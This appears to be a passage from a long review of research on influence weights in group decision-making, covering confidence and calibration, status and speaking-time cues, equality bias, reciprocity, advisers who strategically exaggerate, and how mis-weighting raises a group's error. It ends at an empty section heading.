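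Bullo reports that when members make small errors in perceiving their power, their self-weights stay near the DeGroot-Friedkin equilibrium. If members instead respond to their average power over past issues, their self-weights converge to that equilibrium under certain technical conditions. Knowing their own power more accurately therefore does not bring members' influence closer to their skill.

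In *DGF-Asym*, Husain and Kaiser (2026) tried to add the missing link to skill, using simulated robots that had to agree on the position of a moving target. Each robot estimated its influence from how far others' estimates moved towards the one it had last broadcast, and raised its self-weight when that influence exceeded its recent average. It also gave more weight to peers whose estimates from ten seconds earlier were closer to its current estimate than its own earlier estimate was. This method made the group's estimates steadier than three simpler methods did, including one without the peer weights, but decisions took longer. The robots never received the target's true position as feedback, so a robot whose current estimate was wrong could give more weight to peers that had made the same error.

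## Confidence, status and speaking time as stand-ins for skill

At the first meeting of a new committee, members have to decide whom to listen to without a record of who has been right before. They go by what they can see and hear, such as how confident someone sounds, how much that person talks, and the person's age, sex or job.

Even a weak cue to skill helps in a group's first discussions. Suppose members' true accuracies on yes-or-no questions average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a cue explains 5% of the variance in accuracy. Whether a member answered one question correctly explains about 4%, so the cue is slightly more informative than one observed answer. A record of 20 answers explains about 47%. A sensible group would therefore rely on the cue in its first discussion or two and give it little weight by the twentieth.

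### When confidence is a useful guide

The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of trusting people more the surer they sound, on the assumption that their confidence reflects knowledge. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) credits the idea to Thomas and McFadyen, who showed mathematically that it lets people with common interests exchange information efficiently. It works only if speakers express confidence in proportion to what they know. Common interests matter too, because someone who gains from persuading others, such as a used-car dealer, has a reason to sound sure whatever the facts.

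Following the more confident person can have a large benefit. Suppose Ann and Bob each feel sure about half of the questions, independently of each other, and are right on 90% of those. On the rest they guess between two answers, so each is right 70% of the time overall. If they follow whoever is surer, and pick at random when they are equally sure, they are right 80% of the time. If Bob sounds certain about everything, they follow him whenever Ann is unsure and pick at random when she is sure, so they are right only 75% of the time. If Bob is also right only 60% of the time, the pair's accuracy falls to 67.5%, which is lower than the 70% Ann would get alone.

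Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic with 28 pairs of students, who tried to identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness that the partner could not see. On most trials one likeness was good and the other resembled none of the faces, and the students swapped roles during the session. In a pilot study, people with a good likeness chose the right face 73% of the time and were 71% confident when they did. People with a poor likeness chose the right face 7% of the time and were 38% confident when they chose wrongly.

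The experiment confirmed that stronger evidence made people more confident and that their confidence helped persuade their partners. A second experiment, with geometric shapes, found a much larger effect. In a third, the effect was similar whether pairs met face to face or typed messages, which suggests that people conveyed confidence more through words than through tone or gesture. But the conditions were favourable, because the same person was sometimes well informed and sometimes not, so their confidence could vary with their evidence, and because both partners earned more if they agreed on the right answer.

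Confidence is a much poorer guide when listeners compare different people. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) note that in eyewitness research, differences in confidence between witnesses rarely accounted for more than 5% of the variance in their accuracy, a correlation of about 0.22. One witness may say "certain" when another with an equally good memory says "fairly sure".

Wixted and Wells (2017) are more favourable to confidence, provided that investigators record it when a witness first identifies someone and under good conditions. If an officer then tells a hesitant witness that they picked the right person, the witness may sound certain by the time of the trial. Colleagues can have the same effect on each other. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes many earlier studies in which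 working together made people more confident, often without making them more accurate. A group that wants to use confidence as evidence should therefore ask members how confident they are before the discussion.

### Learning a common scale

Partners who work together repeatedly may learn to express confidence on a similar scale, which researchers call *confidence matching*. Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment by Bang and colleagues in which a computer chose whichever partner's answer had the higher confidence rating. Over many trials the partners' ratings moved closer together, so neither partner's answer was chosen simply because that partner used higher numbers.

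Matching the partners' average confidence helped most when they were about equally able. If one partner is better, that person should be more confident on average, and matching removes this difference along with the differences in style. Matching also cannot help with misleading questions, on which people feel surest of the wrong answer. Asher Koriat found that pairs still follow the more confident partner on these questions, and so do worse than individuals.

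Blanchard and colleagues studied 105 pairs who answered general-knowledge questions without outcome feedback. When partners saw each other's answers and confidence ratings but could not talk, their confidence quickly became more similar, and pairs whose confidence matched more closely gained more accuracy. Talking produced the most accurate decisions overall. Partners who talked also matched each other's confidence, but this did not predict their gains. A likely reason is that people in conversation can ask why a partner is sure and judge the answer itself.

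### What happens when a confident person is wrong

Listeners can also correct for overconfidence by noticing who was confident but wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested whether people do this. Someone is well *calibrated* if their confidence matches their accuracy.

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. They found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one when the witness made no visible error, but less credible when the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief left. In the second, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They first believed the confident one, but switched to the hesitant one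 after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about something else they did that day.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they have evidence about a particular person's calibration, or how well that person's confidence matches their accuracy. Adults use such evidence more readily than young children. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds used both confidence and accuracy to judge informants, but did not judge poorly calibrated informants more harshly.

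The courtroom studies measured opinions about a stranger on paper, but *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) also measured influence. In that study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and earned lottery tickets for accuracy. Each participant had a fictional adviser who was either confident (95% sure on average) or hesitant (30%). On the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants saw the correct weight after each.

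Participants rated the confident, accurate adviser the most credible (4.0 on average), followed by the hesitant, accurate one (3.7), the hesitant, inaccurate one (2.8) and the confident, inaccurate one (2.2). On five further photographs, where the advice came without a confidence level or feedback, participants gave a weight of 0.84 to advisers who had been accurate and 0.54 to those who had been inaccurate. The advisers' earlier confidence made no significant difference to these weights.

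Experience therefore removed the advantage of sounding confident within five questions. But the inaccurate adviser's influence stayed well above zero, even after five errors in a row. Participants had some reason to keep listening, because the researchers had told them that advisers saw a full-body picture and so had better information.

### When checking has a price

Few groups get such clear and immediate results. In a second study with 377 people and five photographs, Sah and colleagues gave some participants free feedback on their adviser's accuracy and gave others no feedback. A third group could buy feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket, and each estimate could earn at most two tickets.

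| Feedback on the adviser | Weight on a confident adviser | Weight on a hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference with free feedback could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Participants without feedback could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, so they could judge advisers only by confidence.

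When feedback was for sale, only 44% of participants ever bought it. Confident advisers most needed checking, but only 35% of participants with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Participants who never bought feedback gave confident advisers twice as much weight as hesitant ones (0.83 against 0.42), while buyers weighted the two almost equally. Because buyers chose to buy, they may have been more careful people to begin with.

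Declining to pay half of the maximum reward for a photograph may have been sensible when only a few photographs remained. Over a long series, though, the habit helps overconfident members keep their influence. They lose influence when colleagues discover their errors, but their confidence makes colleagues less likely to check.

Even free feedback may not stop people from preferring an overconfident adviser if the overconfidence is mild. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone had students compare two fictional financial advisers who judged the chances that various stocks would rise, one who was reasonably well calibrated and one who exaggerated. Students tended to prefer the exaggerator in all three experiments. Sah and colleagues point out that the two advisers always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, and were right about 18 of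 the 24 stocks. The exaggerator was merely 15 percentage points more confident.

Such an adviser can look better on most individual questions. If a stock has a 65% chance of rising, then 65% of the time it rises and a forecast of 80% is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 65%. But the 80% forecast has a higher average squared error, at 0.25 compared with 0.23. Members who count how often a colleague comes closest, as in the 2018 rule, would therefore learn to trust the worse forecaster.

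Speakers also respond to how listeners judge them. Backus and Little (2018) model experts who care about seeming competent. Incompetent experts more often lack an answer, so saying "I don't know" harms an expert's reputation. In the model, checking whether answers were right is never enough to make experts admit ignorance, but honesty is more feasible when evaluators consider how difficult the problem was. After each discussion, a group could therefore ask whether anyone could have known the answer, as well as who got it right.

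Even groups that see the answers may overrate confidence. The model that best predicted influence weights in the trivia teams was one in which members overrate confident teammates. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that people correct for confidence less fully in a conversation than with a single adviser whose results appear on a screen.

### Expectations based on status

A member's status affects their influence before they have said anything. *Expectation states theory*, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed, explains how this happens in groups working on a shared task. Members use one another's social characteristics to form expectations of who will do well. They then give those people more chances to speak, judge what they say more favourably and give way to them more often. The discussion seems to confirm the expectations, because the people expected to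 do well contributed most of the ideas the group adopted.

The theory distinguishes *specific* characteristics, such as training or experience in the task, from *diffuse* ones, such as gender, ethnicity and age, from which people infer general ability. Specific characteristics are often sensible cues. *Status cues and expertise assessment in groups* (Bunderson and Barton) notes that differences in expertise typically go with differences in education, experience and training. *Assessing member expertise in groups* (Barton and Bunderson, 2014) describes people's shortcuts for judging expertise as "efficient but noisy".

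Outcome feedback can correct a wrong expectation about a member only as fast as that member produces results. Suppose a group expects a senior member to be right 80% of the time and a junior member 50%, and holds each expectation as firmly as if it had seen 20 answers from that member. Both are actually right 70% of the time. If each gives an answer in 100 discussions and the group keeps an accurate record, its estimates move to about 72% and 67%. If the low expectation leads the junior member to speak in only 20 of the 100, the group's estimate of their accuracy rises only to 60%, so the error lasts longer.

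Biased judgement of those results slows the correction further. Kellogg Insight's *When What You Know Is Not Enough* (2007) cites research in which women received lower evaluations than men for similar performance and had to meet a higher standard to be considered competent. Most of these studies used traditionally male tasks, and the pattern partly reverses on traditionally female ones. In the 2018 rule, a higher standard means a larger margin α for some colleagues, so two equally accurate members would get different weights even if everyone saw the correct answers.

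The same article describes an experiment by Melissa Thomas-Hunt and Katherine Phillips in which groups did badly at recognizing expertise. Participants ranked items by their importance for surviving an Australian bushfire, first alone and then in groups. The "expert" in each group was the person whose own ranking came closest to that of survival specialists. The expert was a woman in some groups and a man in others. Men and women did equally well at the task, so gender did not indicate skill.

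In Thomas-Hunt and Phillips's study, groups judged women to be less expert than men. They also judged female experts to be less expert than female non-experts, and the female experts reported having less influence than other women did. Groups with a female expert performed worse than those with a male expert, partly because the female expert had less influence on the group's ranking. The researchers argue that a woman who disagreed with the group on a stereotypically male task was penalized both for dissenting and for departing from what others expected of a woman.

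Their measure of influence was the similarity between the expert's ranking and the group's, which can also be high when members agreed from the start. The groups made these judgements after only one task, on which nobody could easily demonstrate the right answer. The experiment shows how far diffuse cues can mislead a new group, but not whether they would still mislead it after many tasks.

Evidence from established teams is more encouraging. In *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, Bunderson (2003) studied self-managed production teams in a large high-technology firm. Specific characteristics (those relevant to the task) better predicted whom members considered expert in teams that had been together longer and shared decisions more widely, while diffuse characteristics (such as gender) were better predictors in newer and more centralised teams. Teams also performed better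 when influence followed specific characteristics more closely.

According to WashU's *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues* (2004), status cues seemed to affect influence through perceived expertise, and Bunderson found no sign that they affected it in any other way. Formal leaders, however, had influence through their position. If status does work this way, a group that corrects its judgments of members' expertise will usually correct their influence too, except for influence that comes with a formal position.

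The difference between newer and older teams is consistent with members learning from working together, but the comparison is between different teams, not of the same teams over time. Teams that judged their members badly may have broken up or changed members before they became old teams, and managers may have left well-functioning teams alone. Education and experience are also only cues to skill. A team that stops deferring to the oldest man and starts deferring to the member with the best degree has probably improved, but it has not yet checked anyone's answers for accuracy.

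### Speaking time

The *babble hypothesis* is that people who talk more are more likely to emerge as leaders, whatever they say. *Testing the babble hypothesis* (MacLaren et al., 2020) found that speaking time had a direct effect on who emerged as leader, even after accounting for intelligence, personality and gender. The effect is therefore not entirely due to generally able people having more to say and also making better leaders. Knowledge of the particular task might explain more of it, since intelligence tests do not measure that.

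LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) repeated the test with a different task, in which 198 students in 38 teams planned a simulated climb of Mount Everest over Zoom. The researchers assigned roles at random and used recordings to measure the share of time each person spoke. Afterwards, members rated who had led the team. Those who had spoken more received higher ratings, and men and women who spoke for the same amount of time were about equally likely to emerge as leaders.

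In *Signaling with babble?*, their paper on this experiment, Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues add that members could readily perceive how much their teammates spoke, so any problem lies in what they inferred from it. Each role came with unique and important information, such as weather forecasts or the climbers' health, so everyone had something useful to contribute, and speaking time was probably a poor sign of who knew more.

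Still, speaking time can be a reasonable cue to skill. It correlates with measures of intelligence, as LSU notes, though it may also reflect dominance. Someone who keeps a discussion organised deserves a high leadership rating, even if their own estimates are no better than anyone else's. Such a rating is not an influence weight, since a group can let one member run the meeting while adopting another's answer. But Littlepage's survival groups did use talking as a sign of expertise when they could not recognise expertise directly.

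When someone speaks can also be informative. In the experiments by Pulford and colleagues, the partner with stronger evidence typically suggested an answer first. In the 2018 simulations, by contrast, late speakers got credit for accuracy that they owed to others.

LSU advises people who share a team with a dominant talker to speak up more, so that the talker stands out less. This would make speaking time more equal, but it wouldn't show the team who is right. To learn that, members would need to compare each person's answers with outcomes over several discussions. The Everest teams rated their leaders only once, after the simulation, so the study could not show whether a talkative member loses standing after repeated mistakes.

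Once results are visible, talking a lot could help or harm a member's reputation. Suppose two members are both right 70% of the time, but the talker answers in 40 of 50 discussions and the quiet member in 10. If colleagues remember only successes, they credit the talker with 28 and the quiet member with 7. If they instead add one point for each correct answer and subtract two for each mistake, the talker has 4 points and the quiet member 1. If both members are right only 60% of the time, the same scoring gives the talker −8 and the quiet member −2.

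## Equal treatment, reciprocity and competition for influence

Even when group members know who is best at a task, they may not let that person decide. They may want to treat everyone equally, or listen most to those who listen to them. Some may compete for influence by saying things they do not believe. Researchers have mostly studied these behaviors in pairs, or with two advisers and one client, because this lets them control each person's skill.

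### What pairs gain by sharing their confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two displays for 85 milliseconds each. Both displays contained six striped patches, and in one display, one patch had slightly more contrast than the rest. Each person chose alone which display contained that patch. If their choices differed, they talked until they agreed, and then both learned the correct answer.

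The researchers measured each person's *sensitivity*, which is how steeply their choices change as the difference in contrast grows. If people perceive the true difference plus a random error with a standard deviation of σ, their sensitivity is proportional to 1/σ. The table shows the sensitivity a pair would reach under four ways of deciding if its members had sensitivities s_1 and s_2. The last three columns give the pair's sensitivity when the better member's is 1.

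| How the pair decides | Pair's sensitivity | Partner has 1 | Partner has 0.7 | Partner has 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin when they disagree | (s_1 + s_2)/2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Learn who is better and follow that person | the larger of the two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Follow whoever is more confident | (s_1 + s_2)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Share what each saw and how reliable it is | √(s_1² + s_2²) | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.02 |

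In the third method, each person's confidence is the perceived difference divided by σ, so its random part has a standard deviation of 1. The random part of the sum has a standard deviation of √2, which gives the formula in the table. The pair does better than its better member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1 (about 0.41) times the better member's.

Below that level, sharing confidence makes the pair worse, even if both people report their confidence perfectly. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains that confidence combines what a person saw and how reliable their perception is into one number, and the listener cannot separate the two. A fairly confident answer may come from a good observer who saw a small difference or a poor observer who seemed to see a large one. A pair that knew both sensitivities could solve this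 by multiplying each person's confidence by their sensitivity, which would make the third method as good as the fourth. For example, if one person is a fifth as sensitive as the other, their confidence should count a fifth as much.

The confidence model fitted the experimental results best. Fifteen pairs with similar abilities did better together than their better member did alone. With 11 other pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to one or both people's displays on some trials. When only one person's display had noise, the pairs did not reliably do better than their better member, and most pairs below the 40% level did worse than that member. However, the noise switched between members at random, so they could not have learned from past results whose judgment to discount.

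Talking mattered more than feedback in this task. Eleven pairs who talked but never saw the correct answers did better than their better member, while 14 pairs who saw the correct answers but could exchange only their choices did not. Conversation can also partly correct for differences in ability. *Does interaction matter?* reports that pairs with similar abilities would do just as well by automatically following the more confident person, but pairs with different abilities do better by talking, because they consider how credible each other's confidence is.

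### Equality bias

Ali Mahmoodi, Bahador Bahrami and colleagues then asked whether people give a partner's opinion the right weight when one of the two is consistently better. Their 2015 paper, *Equality bias impairs collective decision making across cultures*, reports experiments in Denmark, Iran and China. According to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We Give Too Much Weight*, on each of 256 trials, pairs of men saw two pictures of six circles and had to say which picture contained a slightly darker circle. Both answered separately, and if they disagreed, one saw the other's answer and made the final decision.

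The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave their partner's opinion relative to their own, and compared it with an optimal weight. This weight can be inferred from a person's decisions if both people's confidence is known. For example, one person might choose the first picture with a confidence of 4 out of 5, while their partner chooses the second with a confidence of 3 out of 5. If the first person then accepts the partner's choice, they must be giving the partner's confidence more than 4/3 the weight they give their own. Many such decisions together narrow the estimate.

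In all three countries, people gave each other nearly equal weight however much their abilities differed, a tendency the researchers call *equality bias*. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) reports that when two partners disagreed, the better one was right about 70% of the time but gave way in more than 40% of cases. The weaker one was right only about 30% of the time but gave way in only about half.

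A rough calculation shows how much this could reduce accuracy. Suppose the better member is right 80% of the time and the weaker one 63%, which produces the 70–30 split if their errors are independent. They would then disagree on 42% of trials. If each made half of the final decisions and they gave way at the reported rates regardless of who was right, the pair would be right 72% of the time, compared with 80% if the better member always decided. The real loss was probably smaller, because people are more likely to give way when they are unsure.

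The bias persisted when participants saw a running tally of each other's accuracy, when they could earn money for correct answers, and when the researchers secretly widened the gap in ability.

Equality bias differs from the discounting of peers because only the weaker members gave their partners too little weight, while the better members gave theirs too much. Encouraging everybody to stick to their own opinion would therefore correct the better members' error but worsen the weaker members'. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes such a result from an earlier study, in which testosterone made both members of a pair more self-centred and reduced what they gained from deciding together. In the oxytocin study itself, by contrast, better members followed their partners less and weaker members followed theirs more around 50 minutes after taking the hormone, but this finding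 came from an exploratory analysis and needs a new test.

### Answering alone first

*Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may treat each other equally to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for difficult decisions. The procedure may also matter. *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* compared pairs in a visual search task. When both people first made private decisions, they showed equality bias, giving the less reliable partner too much credit. When they negotiated an answer straight away, the more reliable person dominated, as they should have. Pairs that had gained nothing from working together after private decisions improved when they negotiated immediately. Secretly adding noise to one person's display led to a similar improvement.

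One possible explanation is that when two people have already stated different answers, they treat the disagreement as a contest, and always overruling the same person seems unfair. When nobody has committed to an answer, the person who saw the target can simply say so.

Independent answers are the best record of each member's skill, but collecting them before a discussion may make members treat the answers too equally. A group that wants to learn who is skilled could try keeping the answers hidden until the discussion is over, although members would still have privately committed to an answer.

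### Listening to people who listen

How much a colleague influences someone can also depend on how that colleague treats the person's own opinion. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, tested this with partners who were equally accurate but differed in how readily they revised their estimates towards the participant's. Participants watched 91 dots flash up one after another, marked where the first had appeared, and then saw a partner's estimate. On some trials the participant could revise their estimate towards the partner's, and on others they watched the partner revise towards theirs.

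The partners were computer programs, but participants in the first experiment believed their partners were three people in other rooms. All three partners' first estimates came from the same process, so none was more skilled than the others. One partner moved its estimates an average of 55% of the way towards the participant's, another moved 30% of the way, and the third never revised an estimate.

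Participants gave more weight to the accommodating partner, who yielded more, than to either of the others. They didn't treat the stubborn partner significantly differently from the one whose willingness to listen they never saw, so they seem to have rewarded listening more than they punished stubbornness. They liked the accommodating partner more than the stubborn one (7.6 against 5.9 out of 10) but did not rate that partner as more accurate, so misjudging skill doesn't explain why they gave that partner more weight.

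In a second experiment, 30 people worked with a single partner who gave their estimates an average weight of 0.50 in one period and 0.07 in the other. Participants gave the partner about 0.06 more weight in the period when the partner gave them more, whichever period came first. This difference is about 15% of the change in the weight the partner gave them.

Another 30 people did the same task but knew that their partner was a computer. They did not reciprocate, and most gave slightly more weight to the computer when it ignored them. This would make sense for someone who cared only about accuracy, because participants in both groups rated their own performance lower when their partner ignored them. Those who knew their partner was a computer also gave it more weight overall (0.42, compared with 0.34 among those who believed their partner was human).

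People do not always trust computers this much. In the control experiment of *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity*, 36 people who knew their partner was an algorithm gave it an average weight of only 0.28. People can therefore rely too heavily on their own estimates even when no other person is involved. Reciprocity, however, seems to require a partner who might notice and care.

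Reciprocity makes influence more mutual, but the best influence networks are often one-sided, as in the simulations by Moussaïd and colleagues. If people reciprocate, an expert who correctly ignores a colleague loses some influence over that colleague, who most needs the expert's help. The effect in this experiment was too small to undo learning by itself. If both people respond at the 15% rate, a fall of 0.10 in one weight lowers the other by 0.015, which then lowers the first by only another 0.002. Partners in the experiment were equally skilled, so it could not show how people balance reciprocity against clear evidence that one person is better.

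### Advisers who compete for a client

So far, members have given their honest judgement, but people who want influence can also change what they say. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017), two advisers competed for a client who was looking for a coin in a black or a white urn. At the start of each round, the client chose which adviser to follow. Both advisers then glimpsed a grid of black and white squares, whose proportions showed how likely the coin was to be in each urn. Each adviser recommended an urn and gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The client followed the chosen adviser's recommendation, and everyone saw the result.

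In the main experiments, 119 people played advisers, each competing with a computer-controlled rival to influence a computer-controlled client. They generally overstated their confidence, and more so when the client was ignoring them. They exaggerated most when they had recently given better advice than their rival but the client had still chosen the rival. The researchers found the same pattern with 32 advisers who competed for 16 human clients.

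This fits a strategy that the statisticians Bayarri and DeGroot worked out in 1989, in which advisers exaggerate when ignored and hedge when chosen. The fit is only partial, because participants' general overstatement was much larger than the effect of being chosen or ignored. About a third of participants instead expressed more confidence when chosen. People who worried more about others' negative opinions tended to do this, although the correlation was weak (0.25).

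An adviser's stated confidence therefore reflects a desire for influence as well as the evidence. An ignored adviser who deserves more influence may help the client choose better by exaggerating. But the client cannot tell from the exaggeration whether an adviser deserves more influence, because less accurate advisers exaggerate too.

Advisers can also change their recommendation to please the person they advise. Luo, Zhang and Pan (2025), in *Do we advise as one likes?*, study how recipients' opinions shape the advice they get, and call this an alignment bias. Such advice could earn trust in groups that never learn the correct answer, since people there tend to trust advisers who agree with them.

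### How rewarding accuracy can reward lies

Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, analysed a client who updates the two advisers' weights by a rule that seems to reward accuracy. Let c_i be the probability that adviser i gave to the colour that then won. The new weights are

new w_i = w_i × c_i² ÷ (w_1 × c_1² + w_2 × c_2²)

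The client follows whichever adviser has the higher weight. Suppose the chosen adviser has a weight of 0.8 and the ignored one 0.2. Both see evidence that black has a 60% chance of winning, and the chosen adviser reports this honestly. The table shows the ignored adviser's next weight.

| Ignored adviser's stated chance of black | If black wins (60%) | If white wins (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
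| 90% (exaggerated) | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 10% (contradicts the evidence) | 0.01 | 0.56 |

An adviser whom nobody is following can win the client only by lying. The lie fails 60% of the time, but the adviser has little to lose. The chosen adviser can protect themselves by hedging, saying 50% instead of 60%. The liar's weight then rises to only 0.45 when white wins, and the client stays with the chosen adviser.

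The problem comes largely from giving all the influence to the leader. Under this rule, the adviser's stated probability s affects the average logarithm of their weight relative to their rival's through

p × log(s) + (1 − p) × log(1 − s)

where p is the true probability. This is largest when s equals p, so an adviser who wanted to do well by this measure would tell the truth. But an adviser who is behind needs to overtake the leader, and a large gamble can achieve this when small, honest gains cannot.

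A client could remove the incentive to lie, at least for the next round, by multiplying each adviser's weight by c_i instead of c_i² and giving advisers influence in proportion to their weights. An adviser whose rival is honest then maximizes their expected weight by telling the truth. In the example, the ignored adviser expects a weight of 0.20 after telling the truth, 0.19 after exaggerating and 0.17 after contradicting the evidence.

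Kurvers and colleagues tested the strategy in seven experiments, in which 802 people played the client for 20 rounds. One computer-controlled adviser was always honest. The other was honest when chosen, but when it was ignored and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite colour with medium confidence. Participants increasingly chose the strategic adviser, although its recommendations were no more likely to be right than the honest adviser's. The effect was clearest when the evidence was weak. It was not statistically significant in one experiment, where uncertainty was greatest.

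The strategic adviser also gained influence over groups, both when five people chose by majority vote and when pairs discussed which adviser to choose. Individuals and pairs were most likely to switch advisers after they lost a bet and the adviser they had ignored had recommended the other colour.

Clients find such a liar hard to catch because weak evidence often makes honest advisers wrong. If the evidence is right 60% of the time, the liar has about a one-in-five chance of having the better record after 20 disagreements, counting half of all ties. The experiments lasted only 20 rounds, and the advisers did not disagree in every one.

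The clients lost little by choosing the strategic adviser, who told the truth once chosen. In a discussion group the harm would be greater, because members also hear and use the views of people they don't follow. If a group averages the two opinions in the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the lie moves its estimate from 60% to 50%.

### Are near-equal weights a sensible habit?

One defence of near-equal weights is that weights based on a short record of results can be worse than equal ones. This could explain why people begin with equal weights, and why groups with small differences in skill keep them. Such groups also lose little by doing so. A pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.7 reaches 1.20 by treating both members' confidence equally, compared with a possible 1.22. The trivia teams had only 45 questions to learn from, which may partly explain why their weights were too equal.

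Uncertainty about skill does not explain the 2015 results as well. With accuracies of 80% and 63% and independent errors, about 40 trials are enough to identify the better person 95% of the time. The participants had 256, and some also saw a tally. If uncertainty were the only reason they kept equal weights, a larger gap in skill and better information should have made their weights clearly less equal. Uncertainty also can't easily explain why pairs weighted each other better when they skipped their private decisions, since answering privately first gives them more evidence about each other.

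Another defence of equal treatment is that it keeps people contributing. The reciprocity experiments support some of its assumptions, because participants whose partner ignored them thought less of their own performance and gave less weight to that partner's estimates. The difference between human and computer partners is also consistent with this defence, since a computer does not need encouragement. But participants had to give an estimate on every trial, so these experiments do not show that people who are ignored stop contributing.

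Even if giving members equal influence keeps a weaker colleague involved, this is only sometimes worth the loss of accuracy. If two people make independent, unbiased estimates and one's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the other's, the better member's estimate alone will tend to be more accurate than the average of the two.

Better members may have given way too often because they wanted to keep their partners contributing. That motive doesn't explain why weaker members gave way too rarely, since a skilled partner is unlikely to stop contributing because a colleague listens to them more. The weaker members' behaviour fits better with discounting their peers' opinions or wanting an equal say.

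Giving members nearly equal weight might also discourage strategic advice, because they gain less from outdoing a rival if influence hardly depends on past results. Clients in Kurvers and colleagues' study could not weight advisers this way because they had to choose a single adviser in every round.

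## What wrong weights cost the group

Groups often give members more or less influence than their skill justifies. This can reduce the group's accuracy only slightly, or it can make the group less accurate than a member picked at random. The size of the loss depends mainly on how inaccurate the members with too much influence are.

### From weights to error

In the averaging models described so far, influence weights affect the final judgement only through members' social power. Write a_i for member i's power, b_i for their bias (how far off they are on average) and σ_i for the standard deviation of their random error. If the random errors are independent, the group's expected squared error is

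(a_1b_1 + … + a_nb_n)² + a_1²σ_1² + … + a_n²σ_n²

The first term is the square of the members' power-weighted average bias. The rest is the variance V from the section on the best weights. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) use this variance to work out when discussion makes a group of unbiased members more accurate than the plain average of their first estimates, in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*.

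The members of the earlier group have standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5. If the weak member holds 60% of the power and each good member holds 20%, the variance of the group's estimate is 0.04 + 0.04 + 9 = 9.08. Its standard deviation is about 3.0, compared with 1.73 for equal power and 0.70 for the best weights. Adopting the estimate of a randomly chosen member would be slightly better, since the three members' variances average 9.

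| Weak member's share of power (good members split the rest) | Standard deviation of the group's error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 |
| 2% (best) | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.81 |
| 16% | 1.00 |
| 33% | 1.73 |
| 60% | 3.01 |
| 100% | 5.00 |

The group's estimate is more accurate than one good member's only if the weak member holds less than about 16% of the power. If the weak member's share is s, the variance of the group's estimate is (1 − s)²/2 + 25s², which equals a good member's variance of 1 when s is 0.161.

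Some mistakes cost much more than others. If each member's power differs from its best value by d_i, the group's variance exceeds the minimum by

d_1²σ_1² + … + d_n²σ_n²

A mistake about the weak member's share therefore adds 25 times as much to the group's variance as an equally large mistake about a good member's share. If the weak member keeps 2% but one good member has 78% and the other 20%, the group's standard deviation rises only from 0.70 to 0.81, even though the two good members should have equal shares.

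### When the better members have too much power

Giving more power to more accurate members does not always help. Suppose three members' estimates have standard deviations of 1, 1.2 and 1.2. With equal power, the group's standard deviation is 0.66. If the best member has 70% of the power and the others 15% each, it rises to 0.74. A group can reach such weights by rewarding whoever has the best record until that person dominates.

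Tian and colleagues prove that a group does better than the plain average if more accurate members have more power and the ratio between any two members' power does not exceed the inverse ratio of their variances. In the group with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5, the two good members, if equally powerful, can each safely have up to 25 times the power of the weak one. In the group with standard deviations of 1, 1.2 and 1.2, the best member can safely have up to 1.44 times the power of each of the others.

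These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Tian and colleagues give the example of four members with variances of 3, 24, 20 and 2. If the first and last members hold all the power, the group does better than the plain average, even when the first has more power than the more accurate last member. The benefit of excluding the two weak members outweighs the harm of ranking the two good ones in the wrong order.

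### Bias that everyone shares

Changing the weights cannot remove a bias that everyone shares, because the weights always add up to 1. If the members with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5 also each overestimate by 2 on average, the expected squared error is 7 under equal weights and 4.49 under the best weights. The best weights remove most of the variance but leave the 4 that comes from bias.

Discussion can hide a group's error. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people who learn others' estimates typically move towards the more common values. In a biased group, the estimates then cluster more tightly around a wrong answer, and the members' agreement can look like evidence that they are right.

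Reweighting can reduce bias if members are biased in different directions. Suppose the two good members are 1 too high on average and the weak member is 3 too low. The weak member's best share rises from 2% to 11%, and making that change lowers the expected squared error from 1.34 to 1.01. A 25% share would cancel the bias, but the weak member's estimates are so noisy that the group's overall error would be larger.

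### What changes in large groups

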